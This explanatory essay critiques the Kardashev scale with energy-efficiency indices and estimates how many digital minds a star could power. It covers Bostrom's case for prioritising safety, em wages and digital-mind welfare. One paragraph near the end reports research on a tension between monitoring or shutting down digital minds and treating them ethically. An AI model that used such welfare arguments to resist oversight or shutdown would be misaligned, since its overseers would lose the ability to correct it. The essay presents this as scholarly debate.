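By Gurses's count, ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, used about 0.9 joules of electricity for each binary digit of its results, while El Capitan uses 2.6 × 10^-13 joules. Suppose two civilisations each put 10^13 watts into computing, one with machines like ENIAC and the other with machines like El Capitan. Both would have a K of 0.70, but the second would do about 3.5 trillion times as much arithmetic. Several critics of the Kardashev scale have tried to capture this difference by replacing K or using a second number alongside it.

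### Barrow's inward scale

In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the British astrophysicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He reasoned that large-scale engineering takes huge amounts of energy, and that people had found it cheaper to work on small things. *Going Small* (Kottke, 2026) describes a video by the science channel Kurzgesagt that recently brought the scale to a wider public.

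The table lists Barrow's levels, and the last column gives examples that Gurses accepts. Gurses counts a level as reached once people can put one of its objects into a state they have chosen.

| Level | What the civilisation manipulates | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | Buildings and mines |
| II-minus | Genes | Engineered DNA, since the 1970s |
| III-minus | Molecules and chemical bonds | Molecules built step by step to a design, since the early 1900s |
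| IV-minus | Single atoms | Atoms positioned one at a time, in 1990 |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | Laboratory control of single nuclear spins |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Laboratory control of single electron spins |
| Ω-minus | The structure of space and time | None |

Estimates of where humanity stands differ. Barrow thought it had only just entered IV-minus and was "struggling to maintain" V-minus, citing nuclear power and nuclear explosions as evidence of the latter. Ćirković later put humanity at about II-minus. Gurses puts it at VI-minus, but does not count reactors towards V-minus because their operators do not choose the state of any particular nucleus.

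The levels also don't measure quantity. A civilisation that has moved a few dozen atoms in a laboratory gets the same level as one that builds cities atom by atom. The philosopher Clément Vidal has suggested giving each civilisation both a Kardashev type and a Barrow level, which would measure size and fine control separately but still not measure how much a civilisation does with its energy.

### Bits per joule

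Robert Bradbury, who proposed the Matrioshka brain, published *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* with Ćirković in 2006. They assumed that advanced civilisations come to care above all about processing information. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation at 3 K could erase as many bits as one at 300 K with a hundredth of the energy. They wrote that astronomers should "either entirely abandon or significantly modify" Kardashev's classification.

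They expected such civilisations to move their computers to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy and to stay compact. They modelled these civilisations on the city-state, which they thought had a longer and stronger tradition in human history than the empire. Being remote and compact would also help to explain why nobody has detected such civilisations.

But the gain from moving so far is small. Based on Ćirković and Bradbury's figures for starlight and background radiation in the Sun's part of the Galaxy, a large black object far from any star would settle at about 3.5 K. In the emptiest space it would settle at 2.7 K, which would raise the number of bits per joule by less than 30%. Nearly all the benefit comes from getting away from the home star. A high-power computer would need an enormous radiator to get close to either temperature.

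They call the assumption that civilisations maximise efficiency their most controversial one. They defend it by arguing that a civilisation devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want as much computing as possible. But wanting as much computing as possible is a reason to seek more power as well as more bits per joule. A civilisation that wanted unlimited computing would have little reason to remain a city-state if it could build a second city.

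### An efficiency term for K

Gurses (September 2026) keeps K and adds a term for efficiency. The basic unit is an operation that sets one two-way choice in matter to a chosen value, whatever it was before. Switching a logic gate is one example, and placing an atom counts as at least one operation. A civilisation with power P that spends an energy ε on each operation can perform at most P/ε of them a second. The efficiency index is

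B = (1/10) × log10(ε0/ε)

where ε0 is 2.61 × 10^-23 joules, the Landauer limit at 2.725 K, the temperature of the microwave background. The combined index is K + B, and each rise of 0.1 means ten times as many operations per second.

For humanity, Gurses starts with the 6.5 × 10^-16 joules of electricity that a modern logic gate uses per switch. Generating and delivering that electricity takes about 1.5 × 10^-15 joules of primary energy. Dividing ε0 by that primary energy gives 1.7 × 10^-8, whose logarithm is −7.8, so B is −0.78. With a K of 0.73, the combined index is −0.05.

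| Civilisation and its hardware | K | B | K + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1950, ENIAC | 0.65 | −2.31 | −1.66 |
| Humanity in 2025, El Capitan | 0.73 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Humanity in 2025, single logic gates | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Type I, today's logic gates | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0.22 |
| Humanity's present power, Landauer limit at 300 K | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Type II, Drexler's rod logic | 2.00 | −0.66 | 1.34 |
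| Type II, Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.80 |

Humanity, using its present power and perfect hardware, could perform about a thousand times as many operations as a Type I civilisation using today's chips. Over the next few centuries, better hardware could therefore increase computing capacity more than reaching Type I would.

B depends heavily on the chosen operation. Of the operations that people direct, the one that uses the least energy is biological. When a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, follows a gene that people designed, B is −0.46. For a chip factory, counted per transistor made, B is −1.98. The index also assumes that a civilisation uses all its power for the chosen operation, whereas data centres use only about 0.7% of humanity's primary energy.

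Efficiency has improved far more than power use has grown. Switching a vacuum tube in 1950 took about 3.4 × 10^-4 joules, and the energy per switch has since fallen by a factor of 5 × 10^11, or 11.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Over the same years humanity's total power use grew sixfold, from 3.2 × 10^12 to 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

### Why smaller parts do not lower the limit

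Smaller parts account for less than half of the improvement. A gate's switching energy is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. As transistors shrank from about 10 micrometres across in early devices to about 20 nanometres today, capacitance fell roughly 500-fold and the voltage dropped from between 5 and 15 volts to 0.7. Together, these changes cut the energy by 4.4 to 5.4 orders of magnitude, according to Gurses. The rest of the improvement came from replacing vacuum tubes with transistors, which also involved some shrinking.

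None of this changed the Landauer limit, because erasing a bit always halves the number of possible states, whether the bit is held in a vacuum tube or the spin of an atomic nucleus. One laboratory team approached the limit by moving a microscopic bead, far larger than a modern transistor, between two positions. Moving down Barrow's levels therefore can't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

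Below a certain size, a switch can even become more expensive. Confining an electron of mass m to a length l takes an energy of about

ħ² / (2ml²)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 1.5 nanometres this equals the Landauer limit at 300 K, and at 0.1 nanometres, the size of an atom, it is about 210 times as large. A switch that turned this energy into heat at every step would lose by shrinking further.

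Today's gate uses about 230,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K, so its efficiency could double about 18 times before reaching the limit. Gurses cites a finding that computations per joule have doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would reach the limit in 46 years. An industry roadmap projects slower progress, with the energy per switch only halving between 2023 and 2033, which would put the limit almost 180 years away.

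Power has much more room to grow than efficiency. The Sun's output is 13.3 orders of magnitude above humanity's present use, while the energy gates use per operation is only 5.4 orders above the Landauer limit at 300 K. Radiators near the temperature of the sky would extend the possible efficiency gain by at most another two orders. Once hardware reaches the limit, doubling the rate of irreversible operations means doubling the power, unless the civilisation can release its heat somewhere colder. Among civilisations at the limit with radiators at the same temperature, K alone would correctly rank their capacity for irreversible computing.

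### Hashes, allocation, mass and density

*Kardashev's Conundrum* proposes dividing the world's energy use by the number of hashes the Bitcoin network computes each second. A hash is one attempt at the puzzle that Bitcoin miners compete to solve. The resulting energy per hash fell by fourteen orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024.

The paper uses Bitcoin's records because they are public and hard to fake. But world energy use changed by only about 30% over those years, so the measure mostly tracks the size of the Bitcoin network. If Bitcoin's price collapsed and half the miners switched off, world energy use per hash would double, even though no machine had become less efficient. The measure also can't be calculated for a civilisation without Bitcoin.

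A more useful addition comes from Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, who multiplies three quantities:

C = f × P × η

Here P is a civilisation's power, f the share it uses for computing, and η the number of operations it performs per joule. Sharma sets η at 10^12 floating-point operations per joule, for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If humanity used all its energy for such computing, it could perform 2 × 10^25 operations a second. Its actual capacity for AI in 2024 was roughly 1,800 to 11,000 times smaller.

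Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine computing, and that who gets access may matter most. The formula shows how much a civilisation's choices matter, because f can vary widely at the same K. But the calculation treats energy as the only physical constraint. If governments gave a tenth of the world's energy to AI tomorrow, most of it would go unused for lack of chips.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues question the upper limit on Type II. According to Gurses, they read the Kardashev scale as a limit on luminosity and consider civilisations that harvest a star's mass. The Sun fuses about 6 × 10^11 kg of hydrogen a second. A civilisation that removed hydrogen from the Sun and fused ten times as much each second in its own reactors would have a K of 2.16, higher than it could reach using the Sun's light alone, but the fuel would run out sooner.

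The futurist John Smart considers efficiency and density better measures than total power. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has ranked systems by power per kilogram, which is one kind of density. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a 70-kg person who uses 100 watts uses 1.4 watts per kilogram, about 7,500 times as much. This measure favours small, intense systems, and adding idle material to a swarm would lower its score.

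### What a telescope can measure

Astronomers have a practical reason to keep ranking civilisations by power, because they can work out a civilisation's total power and the temperature of its radiators from its waste heat. The temperature sets the Landauer limit, which fixes one part of B. The rest of B depends on how many operations the civilisation performs, and Gurses points out that astronomers can't tell this from the heat. Two swarms could each emit the Sun's output at 300 K and look identical, even if one used machines like El Capitan and the other did 90 million times as much computing with the same energy.

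The critics are therefore right that civilisations with the same K can differ enormously, but none of their measures would help an astronomer detect the difference from another star. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* also argues that a larger civilisation is easier to find because it may send ships and messages between its planetary systems. One civilisation that runs five systems should therefore be at least as detectable as five that run one each.

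The harder problem for astronomers is that efficient civilisations might use so little energy that nobody could find them. That depends on how they spend their savings. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would find more uses. Economists call this a rebound effect. If the energy per operation falls by a factor s and the number of operations grows by s^e, total energy use changes by a factor of

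s^(e − 1)

so it rises whenever e is greater than 1.

The world's fastest supercomputers have followed this pattern. From the 1993 leader to El Capitan, energy per operation fell about 250,000-fold by Gurses's figures, but the leading machine's power use rose about 250-fold because it did some 60 million times as much work per second. That gives an e of about 1.4. AI looks similar so far, since its total electricity use has kept rising while the energy per task has fallen steeply.

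Neither case proves that efficiency caused the growth. Governments may have built bigger supercomputers for other reasons, and the list by definition includes only the largest machines. The power used by each hard disk has fallen: a drive from 2023 uses one three-hundredth of the power of IBM's first, from 1956, although the world now has vastly more drives. A civilisation might also eventually have all the computing it wanted. The evidence does show that better hardware need not make a civilisation quiet, but no one knows whether e would stay above 1 for thousands of years.

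### Growth as a definition of progress

Other critics object to the values behind the scale. Ventura (2026), in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn't Describe Aliens. It Describes Us*, argues that people have turned a tool for finding radio signals into a definition of progress. *Kardashev's Conundrum* cites a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, who argued that current searches can find only civilisations that share a "more-is-better" attitude to energy.

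This criticism does little to weaken the scale as a search tool, because astronomers can look for a bright infrared source whether or not they admire the civilisation that built it. Kardashev assumed continued growth in 1964, but Ventura notes that in 1985 Kardashev also considered that civilisations might gather together instead of spreading evenly through space, partly to make communication easier.

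K is a poor measure of progress, which matters more when people use the types as goals, as SpaceX did when it called its satellites a first step towards Type II. Since 1950, the world's population has grown from about 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion, while energy use per person has less than doubled. On K's logarithmic scale, population growth accounts for about two-thirds of the rise. Whether a larger population is progress is an ethical question that measuring energy use can't settle.

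More energy helps a family that cooks on firewood. But 10^16 watts would give each person now alive 1.2 megawatts, more than 500 times the present average, and nothing suggests that people would live 500 times better. Gurses says that the index that combines energy with efficiency still ignores the value of what a civilisation makes, so a random pattern counts as much as a working machine with the same number of chosen bits.

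### Does physics favour ever greater energy use?

Some physicists argue the opposite, that growth in energy use is close to a law of nature. In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) defend the idea that systems driven by a flow of energy follow the paths that produce entropy fastest. They write that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural".

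Their evidence comes from an experiment with silver flakes in alcohol. They connected two vials of this mixture in parallel to a voltage source, with a resistor to limit the current. The voltage made the flakes line up into chains that conduct electricity, but in 14 of the 15 runs they list, only one vial ended up with a working chain. The final current averaged 97.6% of the maximum the circuit allowed.

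Ordinary circuit theory explains why no chain formed in the second vial. The first chain's resistance fell to about a fortieth of the resistor's, so with an 80-volt supply only about 2 volts remained across both vials, too little to build another chain. Han and colleagues describe this mechanism and see it as a general model of natural selection. At 300 volts, however, chains formed in both vials, so even in this circuit a strong enough supply let both competitors survive.

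The inference from silver flakes to civilisations is very weak. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is heavily debated and can become circular, since one can call any observed rate the maximum that the constraints allow. They avoided this circularity by choosing a circuit whose maximum they could calculate in advance, which nobody can do for a civilisation.

Their forecast extends a growth rate of 1.5% a year, fitted to about two centuries of human energy use, and reaches the Sun's output around the year 4100. It does not come from the experiment either. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that Type II would come 3,000 to 10,000 years after Type I, although their fitted curve would take only about 1,500. A straight line fits the energy record since 1965 as well as an exponential does, so the record does not independently support a law of accelerating growth.

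A more modest version of the argument is plausible. Rivals for a limited supply of energy may have to capture more of it or lose out, as the biologist Alfred Lotka argued about living things a century ago. This could apply to companies or countries, but they can also agree to limit what each one takes.

Even if the law of maximum entropy production were true, it would not favour civilisations over simpler ways of turning light into heat. A cloud of dust that absorbed all the Sun's light and glowed at 300 K would produce as much entropy as a swarm of computers at the same temperature.

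## How many digital minds one star could run

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether it copies a human brain or has some other design. To find how many a star could run, divide the computing its power supports by the computing one mind needs:

N = P × η / c

Here P is the power in watts, η is the number of operations the hardware performs per joule, and c is the number of operations a mind needs each second. Astronomers know the Sun's output well, but nobody knows c to within a factor of a thousand, and η depends on hardware that nobody has built. Counting operations cannot settle whether a digital mind would experience anything.

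### The same division under three assumptions

The supercomputer El Capitan performs 6.1 × 10^10 operations per joule. If a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, running one on such a machine takes about 16 kilowatts. The Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts would then be enough to run 2.3 × 10^22 minds.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital minds ran on equally efficient hardware, the Sun could power 1.9 × 10^25 of them. This estimate doesn't depend on c, because the 20 watts already cover whatever computing the brain does.

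Computers running at the Landauer limit at 300 K could use the Sun's full output to perform about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures a second. If a mind performs 10^15 operations a second and each one erases 100 bits, it needs 10^17 erasures a second, which would use 0.29 milliwatts. The Sun could then run about 1.3 × 10^30 minds.

| Hardware | Power per mind | Minds on the Sun's output | Compared with 8.2 billion humans |
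|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan's efficiency | 16,000 W | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^12 times |
| The brain's efficiency | 20 W | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^15 times |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 0.00029 W | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^20 times |

The highest estimate is nearly 60 million times the lowest, but even the lowest is almost three trillion times the present human population. If the collectors turned only a third of the sunlight into electricity, the first two estimates would fall to a third, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

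### How much computing a brain does

The estimate of 10^15 operations a second comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If each synapse handles 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, then modelling the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

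Another method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, such as the retina's image processing, and scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure what computations the visual cortex performs. The rate at which parts of the brain communicate could also guide estimates, but Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

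The brain's energy use gives a rough ceiling. At body temperature, 310 K, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts can erase at most

20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) = 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second

If everything the brain does that is equivalent to an operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than this. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second. If each mind needed 10^21 operations a second, the Sun could run only 2.3 × 10^16 minds at El Capitan's efficiency.

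These estimates are of how much computing power is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. A faithful copy of a particular person might need far more. Researchers planning whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a scanned brain in software, have estimated the computing power needed for emulations at many levels of detail.

| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Minds on the Sun's output at El Capitan's efficiency |
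|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Signals of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Electrical state of each short stretch of every neuron | 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Proteins and other chemicals in each stretch | 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^11 |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | One, running 430,000 times slower than life |

The estimates in the lower rows far exceed the brain's energy ceiling. They could still be right, because a computer may need many operations to imitate something a molecule does by itself. But brains keep working despite constant molecular noise, which suggests that most molecular detail does not matter to thought. It is harder to say whether it matters to experience, because nobody can test an emulation for experience the way they can test its behaviour.

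Two older estimates, both based on Drexler's designs for mechanical computers, show how much the choice of c changes the answer. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed a c of 10^15 instructions a second and calculated that a mind running at 260 times human speed would use about 16 watts. At ordinary speed that is 0.06 watts, so the Sun could run 6 × 10^27 such minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, divided Bradbury's 10^42 operations a second per star by 10^17 per brain, which gives 10^25 minds. Bradbury's figure assumes only 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, so each mind would use about 10 watts. The hundredfold difference in c accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates. Bostrom's 10^17 comes from his 1998 estimate, which assumes that every synapse handles 100 signals a second, many more than an average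 synapse in a real brain.

### Memory, material and speed

Memory, as well as power, limits how many minds could run. El Capitan is fast enough to run 1,800 minds at 10^15 operations a second each, but its fast memory, about 5.4 petabytes, would hold only 43 if each mind needs 10^15 bits, as Hanson assumed. At that ratio of memory to processing, the El Capitans the Sun could power would hold 5.5 × 10^20 minds instead of 2.3 × 10^22. If a mind instead needed eight bytes for each of 10^15 synapses, it would take 8 petabytes, more than one El Capitan has.

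Builders could add memory, but processors also need to get data from it quickly. For two decades the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which memory can supply them with data has grown only 1.6-fold. Sharing memory would help. Many users of today's AI systems share one stored model, and a million copies of the same digital mind might likewise share most of their memory and store only their differences.

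Material could run out before power does. If builders turned all of Mercury into computers, ignoring what the collectors and radiators need, and used all the Sun's light to run minds, each mind would get 14 kg of hardware at El Capitan's efficiency, 17 grams at the brain's, and a quarter of a milligram at the Landauer limit. A quarter of a milligram of silicon contains about 5,000 atoms for each of Hanson's 10^15 bits, so physics does not obviously forbid a mind that small, but nobody knows how to make one. Hardware that matched the human brain in both power and weight, about 1.4 kg, would need more than twice the mass of the four rocky planets to use all the Sun's light.

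Running minds faster cuts their number in proportion. If every mind ran at a thousand times human speed, the Sun could run 1.9 × 10^22 at the brain's efficiency instead of 1.9 × 10^25. The total amount of thinking would stay the same, because each mind would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider speeds of thousands or even millions of times human speed likely to be possible, though they expect each further increase to cost more as hardware nears its limits. Signal delays would also seem longer to faster minds. At a thousand times human speed, the half-hour a signal takes to cross a 300 K shell would seem to last 20 days.

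### What counts as one mind

The formula assumes that each mind uses a fixed amount of computing, but it can be unclear how many minds a piece of software contains. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives the example of one AI model, running on one cluster of chips, that talks to people as a hundred different virtual friends. That could be one mind, a hundred, or something people have no word for. Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice.

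Shiller counts the friends as a hundred digital minds, because the report defines digital minds by observable traits and the roles they fill. The traits are lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores, and squares the total to get a degree of mindedness. A system with a total of 10 therefore counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. A system can score highly whether or not it feels anything.

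On this definition, Shiller forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several powers of ten. Shiller expects demand, more than computing power, to limit the numbers. The energy figures are consistent with this forecast only if each mind uses little energy or is often idle. If all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 had gone to AI servers as efficient as Nvidia's DGX H200, it would have run about 40 million minds continuously at 10^15 operations a second each.

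In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) define a digital mind more strictly, as a computer system with subjective experience. They surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Assuming that the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040, respondents gave a median forecast that digital minds would together have the same capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation, and a trillion within ten. A few respondents expected this to take centuries or never to happen.

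One respondent calculated that a trillion minds, each needing 10^15 operations a second, would need 10^27 in total, and thought this much computing might well be available. Running them would take 1.6 × 10^16 watts at El Capitan's efficiency, which is more than Sagan's Type I, or 2 × 10^13 watts at the brain's efficiency, which is about as much as humanity uses now. The respondent counted better software as extra computing power. That is reasonable when estimating what tasks can be done, but a program that does the same task with a thousandth of the computing may not have the same capacity for welfare.

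Nor need human-sized minds be the best use of a star. Shulman and Bostrom ask how a mind's capacity for welfare grows with its cost. If welfare rises as c^a, the total for a fixed power supply is proportional to

(1/c) × c^a = c^(a − 1)

When a is below 1, many small minds have more total welfare than a few large ones. At a = 0.5, replacing each mind with a hundred minds a hundredth of its size would raise the total tenfold. When a is above 1, one giant mind would have more welfare than many small ones. They see no reason why human size should be optimal, so the number of human-sized minds may be a poor guide to how much is at stake.

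### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

*Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling space and starlight that could support people goes unused. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^25 minds. That is 10^38 lives a century, or about 10^29 for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom repeats the calculation with only 10^10 biological humans per star. The loss is still more than 10^13 potential lives a second.

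This might seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes the opposite, and the reasoning fits in one line. Suppose a settled future would last T years, people have a chance p of reaching it, and they delay it by d years. With N minds whose lives have an average value w per year, the expected value is

V = p × N × w × (T − d)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so colonising space a decade or a century later would lose only a tiny fraction of the time available. A catastrophe that ends humanity, or permanently ruins its prospects, would lose all of it. If humanity is already very likely to avoid such a catastrophe, raising that probability by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one hundredth of the available time. That is 10 million years if a billion years are available, and Bostrom's estimate is over 10 million. A utilitarian who wants the greatest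 total welfare should therefore give reducing these risks a much higher priority than colonising space sooner.

The priority of safety over speed does not depend on any estimate in this section, because N, the number of minds a star can support, cancels out of the comparison. The result is the same for 10^25 digital minds as for 10^10 humans. N matters when reducing risk is compared with present needs such as treating disease, because the value of a small reduction in risk then depends on how many minds the future could hold.

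The argument depends on giving future lives nearly full weight. Bostrom writes that the loss would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, but even a low discount rate greatly changes the trade-off between risk and delay. At 1% a year, each year of delay lowers the value of everything after it by about 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because it would make a life a thousand years from now count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today.

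### Doubts about experience, new people and tiny chances

An emulated mind might have no experience at all. A computer that simulates a storm does not get wet, and perhaps one that simulates a brain does not feel. The usual reply is that simulating some processes reproduces them, as when a simulated calculator really adds. Simulating a brain would therefore produce experience if experience depends on how a system processes information, but not if it depends on the brain's physical or biological make-up. Behaviour cannot settle the question because, as Hanson notes, an emulation acts like the original brain and so must act as if it feels. He adds that many people would therefore believe it.

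In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds with experience are possible. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously. Even if the estimate is right, it is the probability that such minds are possible, not the share of a star's digital minds that would have experience. If those minds all ran on similar principles, probably either nearly all of them would have experience or none would. A civilisation that wrongly believed its digital minds had experience could use up its star running minds that had none.

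Some philosophers object to counting potential people at all. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this person-affecting view, leaving a star's energy unused wrongs nobody, because the minds it might have supported do not exist. Bostrom concludes that extinction would still be terrible on this view, since each living person would lose perhaps 40 years of life, but that it would be comparable in scale to poverty or disease. He adds that if people alive today might live long enough to share in a vast future, reaching it sooner would matter more, because they have to survive until it arrives.

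A strict person-affecting view implies that a climate policy that ruined the 23rd century would harm almost nobody. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so almost nobody alive then would have existed without the policy. Most people find this conclusion unacceptable. Weaker versions avoid it by giving present people extra weight while still counting future ones. Under these versions the large numbers still matter a great deal, since 10^25 lives can outweigh any modest preference for the living.

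Numbers this large also cause problems for decisions based on expected value, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability. A project with one chance in 10^15 of creating 1.9 × 10^25 worthwhile lives would be worth 1.9 × 10^10 expected lives, more than saving everyone now alive. No evidence could distinguish a chance of one in 10^15 from one in 10^18, so a story with a large enough number in it could persuade anyone who followed this rule to do almost anything.

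People could avoid this by ignoring chances below some cut-off, but that fails when small risks add up. A society that ignored any extinction risk below one in a million could take a million separate gambles, each with a one-in-two-million chance of extinction, and face a 39% chance of destroying itself. Bostrom relies on larger chances, arguing that forecasts of technology are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of dramatic breakthroughs within present lifetimes below 1%, and that a 1% chance of an astronomical good could itself be astronomically valuable. People insure their houses against smaller risks. The objection is therefore stronger against projects that claim a tiny effect on the far future than against reducing a danger already measurable in percentage points.

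### Copied workers and the price of energy

Digital minds could multiply much faster than any energy supply could grow. If copying took an hour and hardware were always available, one mind could become 1.9 × 10^25 minds in three and a half days, after 84 doublings. A swarm of collectors would need months to double even on Armstrong and Sandberg's fast schedule. However much power a civilisation had, its population could grow to use all of it almost at once unless something else limited copying.

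Hanson worked out what this would do to wages. If someone offered to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer (herself a digital copy of a human one), the new copy would start with no possessions but could earn a lawyer's wage at once, without a childhood or training. The lawyer may agree if that wage would cover a life she considers worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying continues until the additional lawyers have driven the wage down to the lowest that any willing upload will accept. Most contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

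Even if most uploads don't reason like the lawyer, a few who do are enough to lower the wage for everyone in the trade, unless someone prevents it. Econlib quotes a passage from *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on such a society, in which wages fall to near "the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains" (an em is an emulated mind).

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a mind at El Capitan's efficiency would cost about $11,500 a year. At the brain's efficiency it would cost $14. Human workers might compete with the more expensive mind in some jobs, but nobody could live on $14 a year. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work). Better technology could keep human wages up for a while, but in the long run land and energy would be scarce, and wages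 could plausibly fall below what a person needs to survive.

Hanson expects total wealth to rise despite low wages, with the gains going to whoever owns the energy, hardware and land. People who owned a share of these could be very rich without working. The forecast of low wages also depends on open competition. A law that limited copying would keep wages up, and so would an agreement among a family of copies to restrict its own numbers, as a company restricts sales of its software. Either the law or the agreement would have to hold even though some workers and employers would gain by breaking it.

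Selection could change what minds want as well as what they earn. Hanson argues that uploads that liked making copies and tolerated hard, short lives would soon outnumber the rest. Such minds might honestly say their lives were worth living, but they would say so partly because minds that felt otherwise had left fewer copies.

### Suffering at the same scale

Bostrom's calculations assume that the lives are good. He calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly consider even present human lives worthwhile and an advanced civilisation could presumably do better. But if the average value w in the formula is negative, the result is an equally vast harm, and a delay becomes a benefit. Raising humanity's chance of survival is then not enough, because the kind of future it creates also matters.

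A population whose lives are good on average could still contain enormous suffering. If one life in a billion were worse than no life, a Sun-powered population at the brain's efficiency would include 1.9 × 10^16 such lives, about two million times the number of people alive today. On some views that Shulman and Bostrom describe, enough happy lives could offset these. On others, there is a strong duty to prevent miserable lives and no matching duty to create happy ones, so the miserable lives would count heavily however well everyone else fared.

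Hanson points out that a thief who stole one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working, leaving no physical evidence. Speed would make abuse harder to stop, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through 11 months while its human overseers slept for eight hours. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, calls suffering an obvious concern and warns that many lifetimes could pass in a few hours.

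Shulman and Bostrom describe how ordinary software practice could lead to very short lives without anyone being cruel, because deleting an outdated mind frees its hardware for a better one. In the society that *The Age of Em* describes, most emulations are temporary copies that last for one short task. If the average life in a population of 1.9 × 10^25 lasted a day, 2.2 × 10^20 minds would end every second. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on whether a copy that ends while its near-twin continues has died or has only lost a day's memories. A copy that had run for years and formed its own friendships would lose much more than a person who forgets an evening.

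There are also reasons to hope that digital minds might live well. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in seconds in a fire but cannot gain nearly as much in the same time. Designers would not have to copy that imbalance, and could make minds free of pain and boredom. But they could also create worse misery than any human has known. In Caviola and Saad's survey of people who study the subject, respondents disagreed on whether digital minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. Some said that minds would be deliberately designed for well-being, while others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. The slight lean is weak evidence that w is positive, and the sign of w determines whether the whole sum is positive or negative.

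Protecting digital minds may conflict with controlling them. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes two dangers that AI development has to avoid together: creating systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Monitoring or shutting down a digital mind could reduce the first danger but increase the second. Monitoring could also reveal hidden abuse, so the two aims need not always compete.

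### Votes and shares

Equal treatment could be fatal to humans. If the Sun ran as many digital minds as it could at the brain's efficiency, an equal share of its output would be 20 watts, which is enough for a digital mind but not for a human body, which uses about 100 watts. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that as digital minds multiplied, an equal universal basic income would fall below what a human needs to live. Equal votes would give the digital minds complete control of the government, including the power to change who owned what.

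They suggest testing any special rule for digital minds by asking whether it would be fair among humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Applying such rules to digital minds therefore need not be prejudice, but it would be prejudice to ignore the interests of a digital mind with the same abilities and experience as a human just because it ran on silicon.

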